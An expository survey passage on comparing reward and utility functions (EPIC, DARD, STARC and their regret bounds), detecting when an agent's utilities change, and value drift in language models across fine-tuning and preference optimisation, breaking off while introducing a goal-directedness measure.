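Regret is the loss, judged by one utility function, when an agent optimises another. It depends on which options the agent has. Here the judge is (0, 1, 2):

| Function the agent optimises | Distance | Regret with all three outcomes available | Regret without the third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 30, 50) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 0.5 | 1 out of a possible 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 out of a possible 1 |

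*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the same structure as the last row. An agent that has learned the wrong order for the two lower outcomes behaves perfectly until the best outcome becomes unavailable, and then picks the worst.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that regret doesn't show whether a result is good or bad in absolute terms. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. If the possible results run from −10 to 10, an agent that loses 40% of that range still achieves 2. If they run from −10 to 2, losing 40% leaves it with −2.8, which is worse than doing nothing.

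### Removing potential shaping

Reward functions need an extra step, because potential shaping can change their numbers without changing which policy is best. Gleave and colleagues' method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first replaces the reward for each step with

reward for the step + γ × (average reward for leaving the new situation) − (average reward for leaving the old situation) − γ × (average reward for all steps)

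The averages are over random actions and random next situations. If shaping lowers the reward for every step out of a situation by 4, the average reward for leaving it also falls by 4, so subtracting that average cancels the change.

Take the earlier example with a road from A to the goal through B and a direct road. The rewards were 0 for A to B, 10 for B to the goal and 3 for the direct road, and shaping changed them to 4, 6 and 3. To keep the averages simple, suppose that γ is 1, that all nine pairs of places are equally likely, and that every other step originally had a reward of 0. The calculation for the step from A to B is:

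| Rewards | Reward for A to B | + average for leaving B | − average for leaving A | − average for all steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 10/3 | 1 | 13/9 | 8/9 |
| Shaped | 4 | 2/3 | 7/3 | 13/9 | 8/9 |

The results agree for every other step too. EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the two sets of results, which removes differences in scale. The investigator has to choose the distributions of situations and actions used for the averages, and also a coverage distribution, which sets how much each step counts in the Pearson distance.

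Gleave and colleagues proved that if each agent follows the best policy for its own reward function, the regret is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the judge's rewards. K measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the steps these agents take. The bound guarantees that regret disappears as the distance goes to 0, but it's loose. Even with K = 1 and γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.01 allows a regret of 1.6 times ‖R‖, and K can run into the thousands in a large environment.

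The distance predicted agents' performance better in practice than the bound suggests. In a maze experiment, two learned reward functions with distances below 0.1 from the true one produced agents that did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, even after the researchers moved a wall. Two others with distances above 0.5 produced agents that did badly.

### Steps that can't happen

The averages in the table include the reward for going from the goal back to B, although no road leads there. EPIC includes such steps because they might become possible in another environment. But if a neural network has learned the reward function from real behaviour, its output for an impossible step may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

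The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) removes shaping by averaging over steps that are possible or nearly so, using a model of where actions lead. It then takes the Pearson distance between the resulting rewards. The investigator needs the model, a distribution over actions and a coverage distribution over steps.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal among bouncing balls. Wulfe and colleagues built a reward function that matched a shaped version of the true one on every possible step and gave random values to impossible steps. Measured on steps sampled from random behaviour, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64 and its DARD distance was 0. An agent trained on it did at least as well as one trained on the true reward.

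In a robot-arm task, EPIC rated a reward function learned from preferences as slightly closer to the true reward function (a distance of 0.165) than one fitted directly to reward values (0.182). But agents trained on the first scored only 33, compared with 82 for the second. DARD ranked the two correctly, though its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 gave little indication of how large the difference in performance would be. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all nearby steps have almost the same reward, as they often do for a robot that moves in tiny increments. Noise in the learned reward can then be larger than the real differences.

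### Keeping only what affects the ranking of policies

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that both methods still count some irrelevant differences. Their Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics are a family of distances that remove shaping and also ignore how an action's reward is spread across its possible results. To calculate one of them, the investigator picks any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and works out the value V of each situation under that policy. She then replaces each reward with the average, over the action's possible results, of

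reward − V(old situation) + γ × V(new situation)

This is how much better it is to take the action once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow that policy from the start.

In the two-road example, an agent at A that picks a road at random can expect 6.5 under both the original and the shaped rewards. The road through B is worth 10, so the step from A to B gets 3.5, and the direct road gets −3.5. The step from B to the goal gets 0, because the agent has no alternative there. Both sets of rewards give the same three numbers, and the calculation uses only steps the agent can take.

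The investigator then divides each reward function by some measure of its overall size and takes the distance between the two. The distance is 0 exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order in that environment. She has to know where actions lead, or at least be able to sample the outcomes, but the comparison doesn't have to depend on which steps the agent took.

STARC metrics also have a stronger connection to regret. Suppose an agent switches from one policy to another that its own reward function ranks at least as high. Skalse and colleagues proved that the loss by the other reward function is at most

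U × distance × (best possible total − worst possible total)

where U is a constant. They also proved a lower bound, because some switch of this kind always costs at least a smaller constant times the same product.

This covers more than the choice of a best option. For example, an agent with utilities (0, 2, 1) is indifferent between the third outcome for certain and a coin flip between the first two, because both are worth 1. Under the utilities (0, 1, 2), the certain outcome is worth 2 and the coin flip is worth 0.5, so switching to the coin flip loses 75% of the possible range. The loss was 50% when the agent picked its favourite outcome.

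Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC for measuring regret relative to the size of the rewards rather than to how much an agent could gain or lose. Suppose two reward functions for a courier give the same huge rewards for teleporting, which the courier can't do, but opposite rewards for everything it can do. EPIC includes the teleporting rewards in its averages, so it can rate the two functions as similar. EPIC can also give a positive distance to functions that rank all policies the same way, so its distance doesn't provide a lower bound on regret.

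DARD has a similar problem, because one of its averages can still include impossible steps. Skalse and colleagues give an example in which three situations follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. In that cycle, two reward functions that give 0 for every possible step can have a positive DARD distance if they differ on impossible ones. Skalse and colleagues add that Wulfe and colleagues didn't prove any bound on regret.

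But Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to remain useful if the environment changed, and they point out that no such distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. For example, regret is always 0 in an environment where the next situation is random whatever the agent does. An investigator who knows which environment the agent will act in should therefore prefer a STARC metric, while EPIC makes more sense if she doesn't.

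Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable STARC metric. In larger environments the distances have to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far too high. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped version of it, when the true distance was 0. They estimated a distance of 1.71 between the original function and its exact opposite. The four alternatives they tried came out in the expected order, but an investigator couldn't have used the estimates to show that two functions were equivalent.

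### Close on familiar situations, far apart elsewhere

A distance based on a sample of situations reflects only the differences that appear in the sample. Suppose one courier values intact parcels and another values a smooth ride. Without foam, a rough ride always breaks the parcels, so both couriers score a rough ride 0 and a smooth ride 1. When foam protects the parcels on a rough ride, the first courier scores the ride 1 and the second scores it 0.

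| Share of rough runs with foam (other runs split equally between rough and smooth) | Distance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 33% | 0.50 |

The couriers' utility functions are the same in every row. Only the situations used to compare them change, so an investigator who reports a distance should also report which situations she used.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to exploit this. In their maze, it equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The table shows the EPIC distance from the true reward for Mirage and two learned reward functions, using three samples of behaviour. The last column gives the true reward earned by agents trained on each function. An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

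| Reward function | Random behaviour | Expert behaviour | Mixture of both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned by an IRL method | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked almost perfect when tested on expert behaviour, because experts go straight to the goal and never approach the remote spot. Random behaviour rarely reached that spot either. A mixture of expert and random behaviour did reach it, because the expert moves got the agent around the wall and the random moves then took it off the usual path. A trained agent looks for the highest reward it can find, so it is likely to end up where the two functions differ.

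### Small samples and rankings

Real data often cover only a small part of an environment. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a grid with 100 squares. There are at least 10,000 conceivable steps between squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Missing steps distort the averages in EPIC and DARD, while STARC metrics require value functions that can take a lot of computation. Nyanhongo and colleagues added further averages to EPIC's formula to make it less sensitive to the gaps. They then used the new distance to classify agents by reward functions inferred from their behaviour, and report that it placed rewards from the same agent closer together, and rewards from different agents further apart, than earlier distances did.

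An investigator can also compare rankings instead of sizes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward function's ranking of courses of action with a person's. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked differently, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and calculating it doesn't require the person's reward function. Potential shaping doesn't change it if behaviour goes on forever and all the options have the same starting conditions.

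The coefficient detects differences in strength of preference only if the options include suitable gambles. In an example from the paper, a safe drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Another reward function that puts the crash at −200 ranks the three the same way, so the coefficient is 1. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4 under the first function and −11 under the second, so they disagree about whether it beats staying parked. Adding this gamble to the options leaves five of the six pairs in agreement and lowers the coefficient to 0.67.

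The coefficient also needs enough comparisons. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which used the coefficient to select reward functions for a racing game, found that it predicted success reliably only above a certain number of preferences. The full dataset had 400 preferences, but the main experiments collected at most 40.

### The problem of units

All these measures discard the unit of utility by design. They can show that an agent's later preferences are the opposite of its earlier ones, but not whether the agent wants its new favourite outcome more strongly than it wanted its old one.

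Suppose a woman's utilities for three careers are (0, 1, 2) at 20 and (0, 2, 1) at 50. If we add the two functions to find the best career for her whole life, we get (0, 3, 3), a tie between the second and third. But we could equally well write her later utilities as (0, 20, 10). The sum would then be (0, 21, 12), and the second career would be best. If we multiplied her earlier utilities by ten instead, the third would be best.

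None of this changes any choice she would make at either age, including choices between gambles. Her choices don't fix the unit of her utilities at 20 or at 50, so we can't work out how to convert one unit into the other, even from a complete record of her choices at both ages. The economist Lionel Robbins made a similar argument in the 1930s about comparing different people's utilities.

A person's choices at 20 may affect her life at 50, for example if she pays into a pension, but they show only how much she cares at 20 about her later life. Someone who neglects her future at 20 may still have very strong wants at 50.

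One reply is to choose the units by a rule, such as giving each self the same range of utilities or the same variance. These rules can give different results. Suppose there are four careers. The earlier self values only the first, with utilities (1, 0, 0, 0), and the later self values the second and third equally, with utilities (0, 1, 1, 0). With equal ranges, the first three careers tie. With equal variances, the first wins, because the earlier self's utilities vary less and the rule scales them up more. We were also trying to find out whether one self has stronger wants overall, and both rules assume that neither does.

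Noisy choices don't provide a unit of utility on their own, because their frequencies depend on β as well as on the utility gap. An agent that starts picking its favourite more reliably may have stronger preferences or may just have become more careful.

A better reply is to find something that probably matters equally to both selves. Suppose that at 20 the woman would have put up with 5 days of toothache to get her favourite career rather than her second choice, and that at 50 she would put up with 20 days. If a day of toothache is equally bad for her at both ages, her later preference is four times as strong. Her choices can't confirm that assumption, but other evidence might, such as how she describes the pain and how her body reacts to it. Such comparisons are usually easier between two stages of one life than between two strangers, because the stages tend to have more in common.

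The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's theory of how people should decide when their values change depends on such comparisons. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and proposes that she judge her options by a weighted average of the selves' utilities. He argues that these utilities can be compared, and leaves her considerable freedom in choosing the weights. But doubling a self's weight has the same effect as doubling all its utilities, so even if the woman gives her two selves equal weight, she won't know which career to choose until she has settled on a common unit.

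## Detecting that an agent's utility function has changed

Suppose a courier robot took the fast route on 80% of its runs in winter and takes it on 60% in spring. A change in its utilities could explain the drop, but so could a change in its beliefs, its options, its driving skill or the reliability of its choices. To show that the utilities changed, an investigator has to rule out the other explanations.

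### Six explanations for one drop

In winter, the fast route saved the robot 15 minutes, each worth 0.1 to it. A broken parcel lowered its utility by 10, and it believed that the cobbles broke 5% of parcels. The fast route was therefore better by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and β was ln 4. The drop from 80% to 60% in how often the robot chooses the fast route lowers the log-odds of that choice from 1.39 to 0.41. If β hasn't changed, the utility gap has shrunk in proportion, from 1 to about 0.3.

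| What changed | How it lowers the share to 60% | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The robot took more careful runs by chance | Collect more runs |
| Its options | Roadworks close the fast route on a quarter of runs, and 0.75 × 80% = 60% | Count only runs when both routes were open |
| Its beliefs | It now thinks that 12% of parcels break, so the gap is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 | Set the breakage rate to 5% and let the robot learn this |
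| Its skill | It drives more slowly on cobbles and saves only 8 minutes, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | Time its runs, or let it choose a route for a robot that still drives at the old speed |
| The reliability of its choices | β has fallen from 1.39 to 0.41 | Look at its choices between another pair of options |
| Its utilities | A broken parcel now costs it 24, so the gap is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 | Rule out the rest, then test the new value in other choices |

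How easily she can rule out chance depends on the number of runs. If the robot went fast on 6 spring runs out of 10, that result is only 2.8 times as probable if the true share of fast runs is 60% as it is if the share is 80%. With 60 fast runs out of 100, the ratio is about 35,000. Both ratios somewhat overstate the evidence for a change, because she picked the figure of 60% after seeing the data. If she also searched the log for the date with the sharpest drop, she should demand stronger evidence, because checking many dates makes her more likely to find a drop by chance.

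Beliefs are harder to separate from utilities, because the robot's choice of route depends only on the breakage rate it expects multiplied by the utility it loses when a parcel breaks. Raising the rate from 5% to 12% has the same effect as raising the loss from 10 to 24. The investigator can adjust the padding until 5% of parcels break on the cobbles, then give the robot enough runs to learn this rate. The robot will return to 80% if it had only come to expect more breakages, and stay at 60% if it had come to care more about parcels.

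She needs a second pair of options to check β. Suppose the robot also chooses between two charging stations, and in winter it chose the nearer one 70% of the time, a log-odds of 0.85. If only β has fallen, every log-odds shrinks to 29% of its old value, so the 0.85 becomes 0.25 and the robot should now split its visits about 56:44. If the split is still 70:30, the change is specific to the two routes. With 70 visits out of 100 to the nearer station, the likelihood ratio is more than 50 to 1 against a fall in β alone.

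A split of 56:44 could mean either that β had fallen or that the robot cared 29% as much about everything as it used to. Its choices depend only on the product of β and the utilities, so we can't distinguish these two changes by offering it any pair of options.

If the agent is a program and someone kept a copy of the winter version, the investigator can run that copy in spring conditions. If the copy also goes fast on 60% of runs, the cause lies in the robot's surroundings or its body. If it goes fast on 80%, something in the software has changed. In that case, she can give the spring version its winter map to see whether that restores the old behaviour.

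Once she has ruled out every other explanation she can think of, she should check whether the new utilities predict choices she didn't use to estimate them. In winter, the robot would have accepted a delay of up to one minute to avoid a 1% risk of breaking a parcel. If a broken parcel now lowers its utility by 24, it should accept a delay of up to 2.4 minutes to avoid the same risk, on any route. She can then use a distance such as a STARC metric to measure how much the whole utility function has changed.

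### The smallest change in taste

Economists have the same problem when a shopper's purchases contradict one another. Ben bought 2 loaves and 4 apples in week 1 and 4 loaves and 2 apples in week 2. Each time he spent 10 euros, although the other basket would have cost only 8. A change in taste would explain this. *Prices versus preferences* (Adams, Blundell and colleagues, 2015) develops a method for finding the smallest change in taste that would explain such purchases.

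They write the shopper's utility in period t as

v(basket) + αₜ × (quantity of one good)

where v stays the same and αₜ is the shift in the shopper's taste for that good. A shopper who has gone off a good behaves like one with the old tastes who faces a higher price for it. For example, if an apple is worth w euros less to Ben in week 2, he acts as if apples cost 1 + w euros each instead of 1. At that price his week 2 basket costs 10 + 2w and his week 1 basket costs 8 + 4w. Once w is more than 1, the week 1 basket is the more expensive one, so he no longer appears to be rejecting something he could have afforded. A fall of just over 1 euro in what an apple is worth to him therefore explains both purchases.

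With longer records, the investigator adds the taste shifts to Afriat's inequalities and uses a computer to find the solution with the smallest sum of squared shifts. The shifts are in units of utility, which mean little on their own, so she divides each shift by the utility of an extra euro in that period to get a change in willingness to pay.

The method needs an assumption about which good the shopper's tastes changed for. Ben's purchases can be explained equally well by his coming to value a loaf just over 1 euro more. Adams and colleagues also prove that changing tastes for a single good can explain any record in which the shopper never buys the same quantity of that good twice. Finding a taste change that fits is therefore not evidence that one happened, although its size can be informative. A minimum of zero doesn't show that tastes stayed the same either, because they may have changed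 without leading to a contradiction.

Adams and colleagues used the method to study how much of the fall in British smoking since 1980 was due to higher prices and how much to changing tastes. The household survey they used didn't follow the same people over time, so they followed groups born in the same years. They also had to assume that changes in taste never altered people's order from lightest to heaviest smoker at given prices and budgets. They found that tastes had shifted further away from tobacco among more educated groups.

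The "tastes" that Adams and colleagues study probably include beliefs. They chose tobacco partly because people had become more aware of its effects on health. A smoker who cuts down after learning that cigarettes cause cancer may have wanted a long life all along. The method assigns utilities to cigarettes rather than to their effects, so it counts this as a change in taste.

### Finding the date of the change

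An investigator often doesn't know when a change happened. *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* (Aprem and Krishnamurthy, 2016) assumes a single change at an unknown time τ. Before τ the agent's utility is v(x), and from then on it is v(x) + α·x, where α contains a fixed increase in liking for each good. The investigator tries each possible τ and checks whether any v and α satisfy the inequalities.

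Suppose Ben faces the first set of prices in weeks 1 to 3 and buys the first basket each time, then faces the second set in weeks 4 to 6 and buys the second basket. If his tastes changed at the start of week 3, they were the same in weeks 3 and 4, but his purchases in those weeks contradict each other. Similar contradictions rule out every other date except week 4. In most records, the purchases in some weeks don't contradict any others, so several dates fit the data.

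Recording errors can also create contradictions. Aprem and Krishnamurthy describe a test in which the investigator calculates the smallest allowance for error, in euros, that would make the purchases consistent with a fixed utility function. For Ben's two weeks, that allowance is 2 euros. She then calculates how often recording errors alone would require an allowance that large. If they often would, she has no reason to look for a change.

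A more traditional method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. For the courier, each careful run adds ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69, because careful runs are twice as likely at the new share as at the old one. Each fast run subtracts ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.29, but the total never goes below zero. While the true share is 80%, the total tends to fall. After the share drops to 60%, the total rises by about 0.1 per run on average, so an alarm set at 4.6 would go off after roughly 40 runs. Aprem and Krishnamurthy point out that CUSUM requires a specific formula for the agent's utility, while their method only requires the utility function to have a reasonable general shape.

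One method for detecting changes in a utility function has been applied to Yahoo search data, where it can reportedly detect outside events that affect what people search for. This could help spot an epidemic early. However, a detected change may tell us little about people's deeper values. During a flu outbreak, people search for symptoms more often, but they probably care about their health as much as before.

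### Rewards that vary over time

An agent that plans ahead can change its behaviour over time even if its reward function, beliefs and options stay the same. For example, a robot with an hour of battery left may set out to fetch a parcel half an hour away, but with 20 minutes left it will not. An investigator therefore can't detect changes in the reward function just by looking for changes in the policy.

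Letting rewards vary over time also makes them harder to identify, because the investigator has to guess the value of being in each situation separately at every time step. Each set of guesses gives a different sequence of reward functions that fits the agent's behaviour perfectly.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, propose explaining the agent's behaviour with the sequence of reward functions that has the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards to find the longest stretch that a single reward function can explain, then does the same for the steps before it. They prove that no other solution has fewer changes. The investigator has to know where actions lead and have at least an estimate of the agent's policy at every step, which usually means watching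 many runs. The method assumes that changes are rare, so she would need a different assumption if the reward function drifted gradually.

Shehab and colleagues mention earlier methods that treat rewards as a random walk, drifting a little at each step, or that require the investigator to know how many reward functions there are. Their second method assumes that a few features explain all the rewards and that only the features' weights vary. For example, a mouse in a maze might head for water until it has drunk and then head for its nest. Two features, water and nest, would be enough to explain its rewards, with the weight on water falling as the mouse drinks.

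Whether the mouse's reward function has changed depends on how the investigator describes the situation. If the description includes the mouse's thirst, one fixed reward function covers the whole visit, in which water is worth a lot to a thirsty mouse and little to one that has just drunk. If the description leaves thirst out, the reward for water has to change during the visit. The fixed function is more useful because it also predicts what the mouse will do when it gets thirsty again.

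An agent whose values seem to have changed may also just have moved on to the next part of a plan. A robot that visits three depots and then goes home appears to value a different place at each stage. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues, 2018) explains such behaviour through subgoals. It builds on a model in which the agent picks a subgoal at each decision and then follows the noisy choice rule to reach it.

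The investigator doesn't have to specify the number of subgoals in advance. Before using evidence from a new decision, the original model gives each known subgoal a probability proportional to the number of decisions already assigned to it, and keeps a small weight for a new subgoal. If six decisions have been assigned to the first depot and three to the second, and the weight for a new subgoal is 1, the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. That model ignores the order of the decisions. Šošić and colleagues changed it so that decisions close together in time or space are more likely to share a subgoal, and report that their version predicts behaviour significantly better. An investigator can find out whether a new subgoal belongs to an old plan by watching whether the sequence of subgoals repeats.

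### Agents that are still learning

A learner's behaviour changes as its beliefs change, so an investigator who ignores learning may wrongly conclude that its rewards have changed. But the way an agent learns can also be evidence of what it values. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) compared simulated learners with simulated experts that made random mistakes but never changed their policy.

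In their simplest example, an agent can press one of two buttons, and each produces an apple or a banana. Suppose both fruits are equally likely from either button. An expert knows this and presses each button half the time, so its choices don't show which fruit it prefers. A learner doesn't know the chances. Suppose it values its favourite fruit at 1 and the other at −1, has β = ln 4, and initially rates both buttons at 0. It presses the left button and gets an apple. If it prefers apples, it now rates that button at 1 and presses it again with a probability of 80%. If it prefers bananas, it rates the button at −1, and the probability is 20%. Pressing the left button again is therefore 4 to 1 evidence that the learner prefers apples.

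A learner's choices can even reveal differences due to potential shaping, which an expert's choices can't. In the earlier example with two roads, the step from A to B has a reward of 0 in the old version and 4 in the shaped version, and the direct road has a reward of 3 in both. Suppose a learner rates each step at its immediate reward plus its current estimate of the place it leads to, and all estimates start at zero. After one trip on each road, it rates the step to B at 0 in the old version and 4 in the shaped version, so it prefers the direct road in the old version and the road through B in the shaped one. After another trip through B, it rates that road at 10 in both versions, so its preferences no longer differ.

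Giles and Chan tested this with another kind of learner and four reward functions that differed only by shaping. The observer became practically certain which function was right after watching a learner with β = 5 for up to 500 runs, but got no information about this from watching an expert.

Learners aren't always more informative than experts. In a grid of 25 squares with two rewards of unknown size, the learner revealed more than the expert when β was 2, but less when β was 10. The observer also has to know that it's watching a learner. In the same grid, an observer that mistook a learner for an expert, or the reverse, gave the right reward function a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 runs. Mistakes about the details of the learning process usually did much less harm. All these agents were simulated, and the observer knew a lot about how they worked. With people,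 a simpler precaution is to record their choices only after they've practised.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, infer rewards from the size of each adjustment an agent makes while it learns. They assume that the agent uses a standard learning rule, in which

change in policy = learning rate × reward × direction

where "direction" is the adjustment that would make the action just taken more likely. (Rewards later in a run also count for less.) Suppose a robot is equally likely to take either route, so that the direction after a fast run is 0.5 in units of log-odds, and its learning rate is 0.1. If a fast run raises its log-odds of going fast by 0.1, the reward must have been 0.1/(0.1 × 0.5) = 2.

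The observer can't see the policy directly, so Sivakumar and colleagues estimate it from bundles of consecutive runs. A small bundle gives a noisy estimate, while a large one combines runs from before and after a lot of learning. The observer must also know the learning rate, because a fast learner with small rewards makes the same adjustments as a slow learner with large ones. If the rate in the example were really 0.2, the reward would be 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) discusses algorithms that use a learner's noisy adjustments to track a utility function as it changes.

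### Language models during training

Researchers can save copies of a language model throughout its training and ask each copy the same questions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* with four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They started with base models, which have learned only to continue text, and followed them through two further stages of training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better.

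The researchers asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. They used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. They measured drift as the change in the average probability of each stance.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the training examples. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, raised its probability of taking a supportive stance by 0.15. These shifts match the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and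 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

Some of this early drift may be a change in how the models speak rather than in their values. A base model has to learn to answer questions at all, and it may learn to avoid taking sides as part of that manner of speaking. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers and tended to be noncommittal. Asking the models to choose between policies, in several wordings, would help to show whether their preferences had also changed.

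Bhatia and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that preference optimisation with two popular datasets caused little or no further drift. Support on climate change rose by 0.20 with the training method PPO and by 0.27 with another, SIMPO, which is more than the effect of Alpaca on immigration. Still, the better and worse answers in these datasets mostly differed in style rather than stance, so the models had little to learn values from.

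To test the methods with a clearer signal, the researchers made 9,453 pairs of answers in which one supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers on immigration as better, support in the smallest Llama model rose by 0.53 with DPO, by 0.15 with SIMPO and not at all with PPO. PPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and weakening that penalty allowed more drift. DPO strengthened a model's existing leanings more easily than it reversed them. The training method may therefore be the only reason a model doesn't change during training.

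Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data more closely. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied the share of training answers that matched each group from 0% to 100%. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO (a method that rewards a model's own answers), and SFT followed by both in either order.

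A group's agreement score is the number of a model's answers that match that group's majority, divided by the number that match either group's majority. A model that matches Democrats on 60 questions, Republicans on 30 and neither on 10 has a Democratic score of 60/90, or 0.67. On questions that the training data covered in different wording, all five training paths exaggerated the imbalance in the data. The exaggeration was smallest when training ended with GRPO, and letting the models reason before answering reduced it. On new questions, the models' answers shifted in the same direction but by less.

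The researchers then tried to remove the preferences they had created in 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose Democratic scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version back to 0.5. DPO on a balanced mixture left the scores close to where they had started, and versions with extreme preferences needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach 0.5. On the training paths that included GRPO, some versions did not return to balance with any mixture.

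Models with similar preferences can also react differently to pressure, depending on how they got those preferences. The table covers versions of Llama that favoured Democratic answers after two stages of training. It shows how many of those answers switched to the Republican majority's answer after each intervention.

| Preference after the first stage | Prompt tells the model to give the Republican answer | Researchers scale down the last training update | Researchers train the model on Republican answers |
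|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

The versions that had once favoured Republican answers were the hardest to sway with a prompt but the easiest to change by altering their weights. The 59% is unsurprising, because scaling down the last update partly undoes the training that reversed their preference. The effect of further training is more informative, especially after three stages, when it switched 83% of these versions' answers, compared with 28% for versions that had favoured Democratic answers from the start. An investigator who saw only the models' current answers would miss this difference.

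Training on data that don't mention values can also change a model's values. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite preferences answer ordinary test questions, such as school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models' preferences moved towards those of the models that wrote the answers. An investigator therefore can't rule out a change in a model's values just because its new training data contain no opinions.

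### New values or old ones worked out

Suppose an investigator has ruled out the other explanations and is confident that an agent's utilities have changed. The agent may have replaced its old values, or it may have worked out what they implied. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, distinguishes three kinds of value change in people:

- Replacement: a woman who ate meat comes to believe that animals matter morally and becomes a vegetarian.
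- Development: a man who values courage comes to value compassion as well.
- Refinement: Clara, who thought honesty meant not saying false things, decides that it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

Replacement reverses choices the agent has made before, so an investigator can detect it by offering the agent the same choices again. But Clara would still refuse to tell an outright lie, so her refinement would show only in new cases, such as a chance to mislead someone with a true statement. If her old preferences didn't rank such cases at all, her new utility function may agree with every choice she made in the past.

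Ammann considers a change in values genuine if it could have gone differently. This is her answer to the objection that Clara's values never changed because her idea of honesty already contained the broader one. Clara might instead have decided that white lies are acceptable, or that what matters is being honest willingly. Similarly, a child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may come to support a strong state that keeps the peace. If the outcome depends on the child's experience, the child's early values didn't determine it.

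Another objection is that only superficial values change, while the fundamental ones they serve stay fixed. Ammann gives the example of someone who likes chocolates and loses interest in a yellow box on learning that it's empty. The objection is right in that case, and an investigator can confirm it by refilling the box. It's less clear for Garry, who learns to love poetry. He may always have wanted pleasure and merely found a new source of it. To find out, the investigator could offer him something else he enjoys just as much. If he gives up poetry without regret, it was a means to pleasure, but if he keeps reading, he probably now values poetry for itself.

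Ammann argues that it's unrealistic to think everything people come to value was already latent in them, because they meet situations they had never imagined. She adds that latent values explain little, since nobody can say what they are until the person has developed them. Her objection seems right in general, but in some cases a person's old values may have settled a new question, and the person needed time to see it.

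Researchers can't rerun a person's life, but they can train copies of a language model in different ways. The same Llama model became neutral on immigration with one dataset and supportive with another, so its original values can't have determined the result, and both changes were genuine by Ammann's standard. But that standard is easy to meet, because strong enough training could probably push a model in almost any direction. A stricter test would give every copy the same facts and arguments in different orders. If all the copies reached the same new values, they may well have worked out what their old values implied. If they reached different values, their old values hadn't determined the new ones.

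## Weighing the evidence for rival utility functions

An investigator often has several explanations for the same behaviour, and some of them may not involve a utility function. She can compare them by calculating how probable each one makes everything she has observed, including the results of her experiments. Methods differ mainly in what they compare a utility function with.

### Evidence against random behaviour

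MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare it with random choice. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), shows how much better a utility function predicts an agent's behaviour than random guessing does. To calculate it, an investigator takes three steps:

1. For every level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, these policies all follow the noisy choice rule, with a different β for each level.
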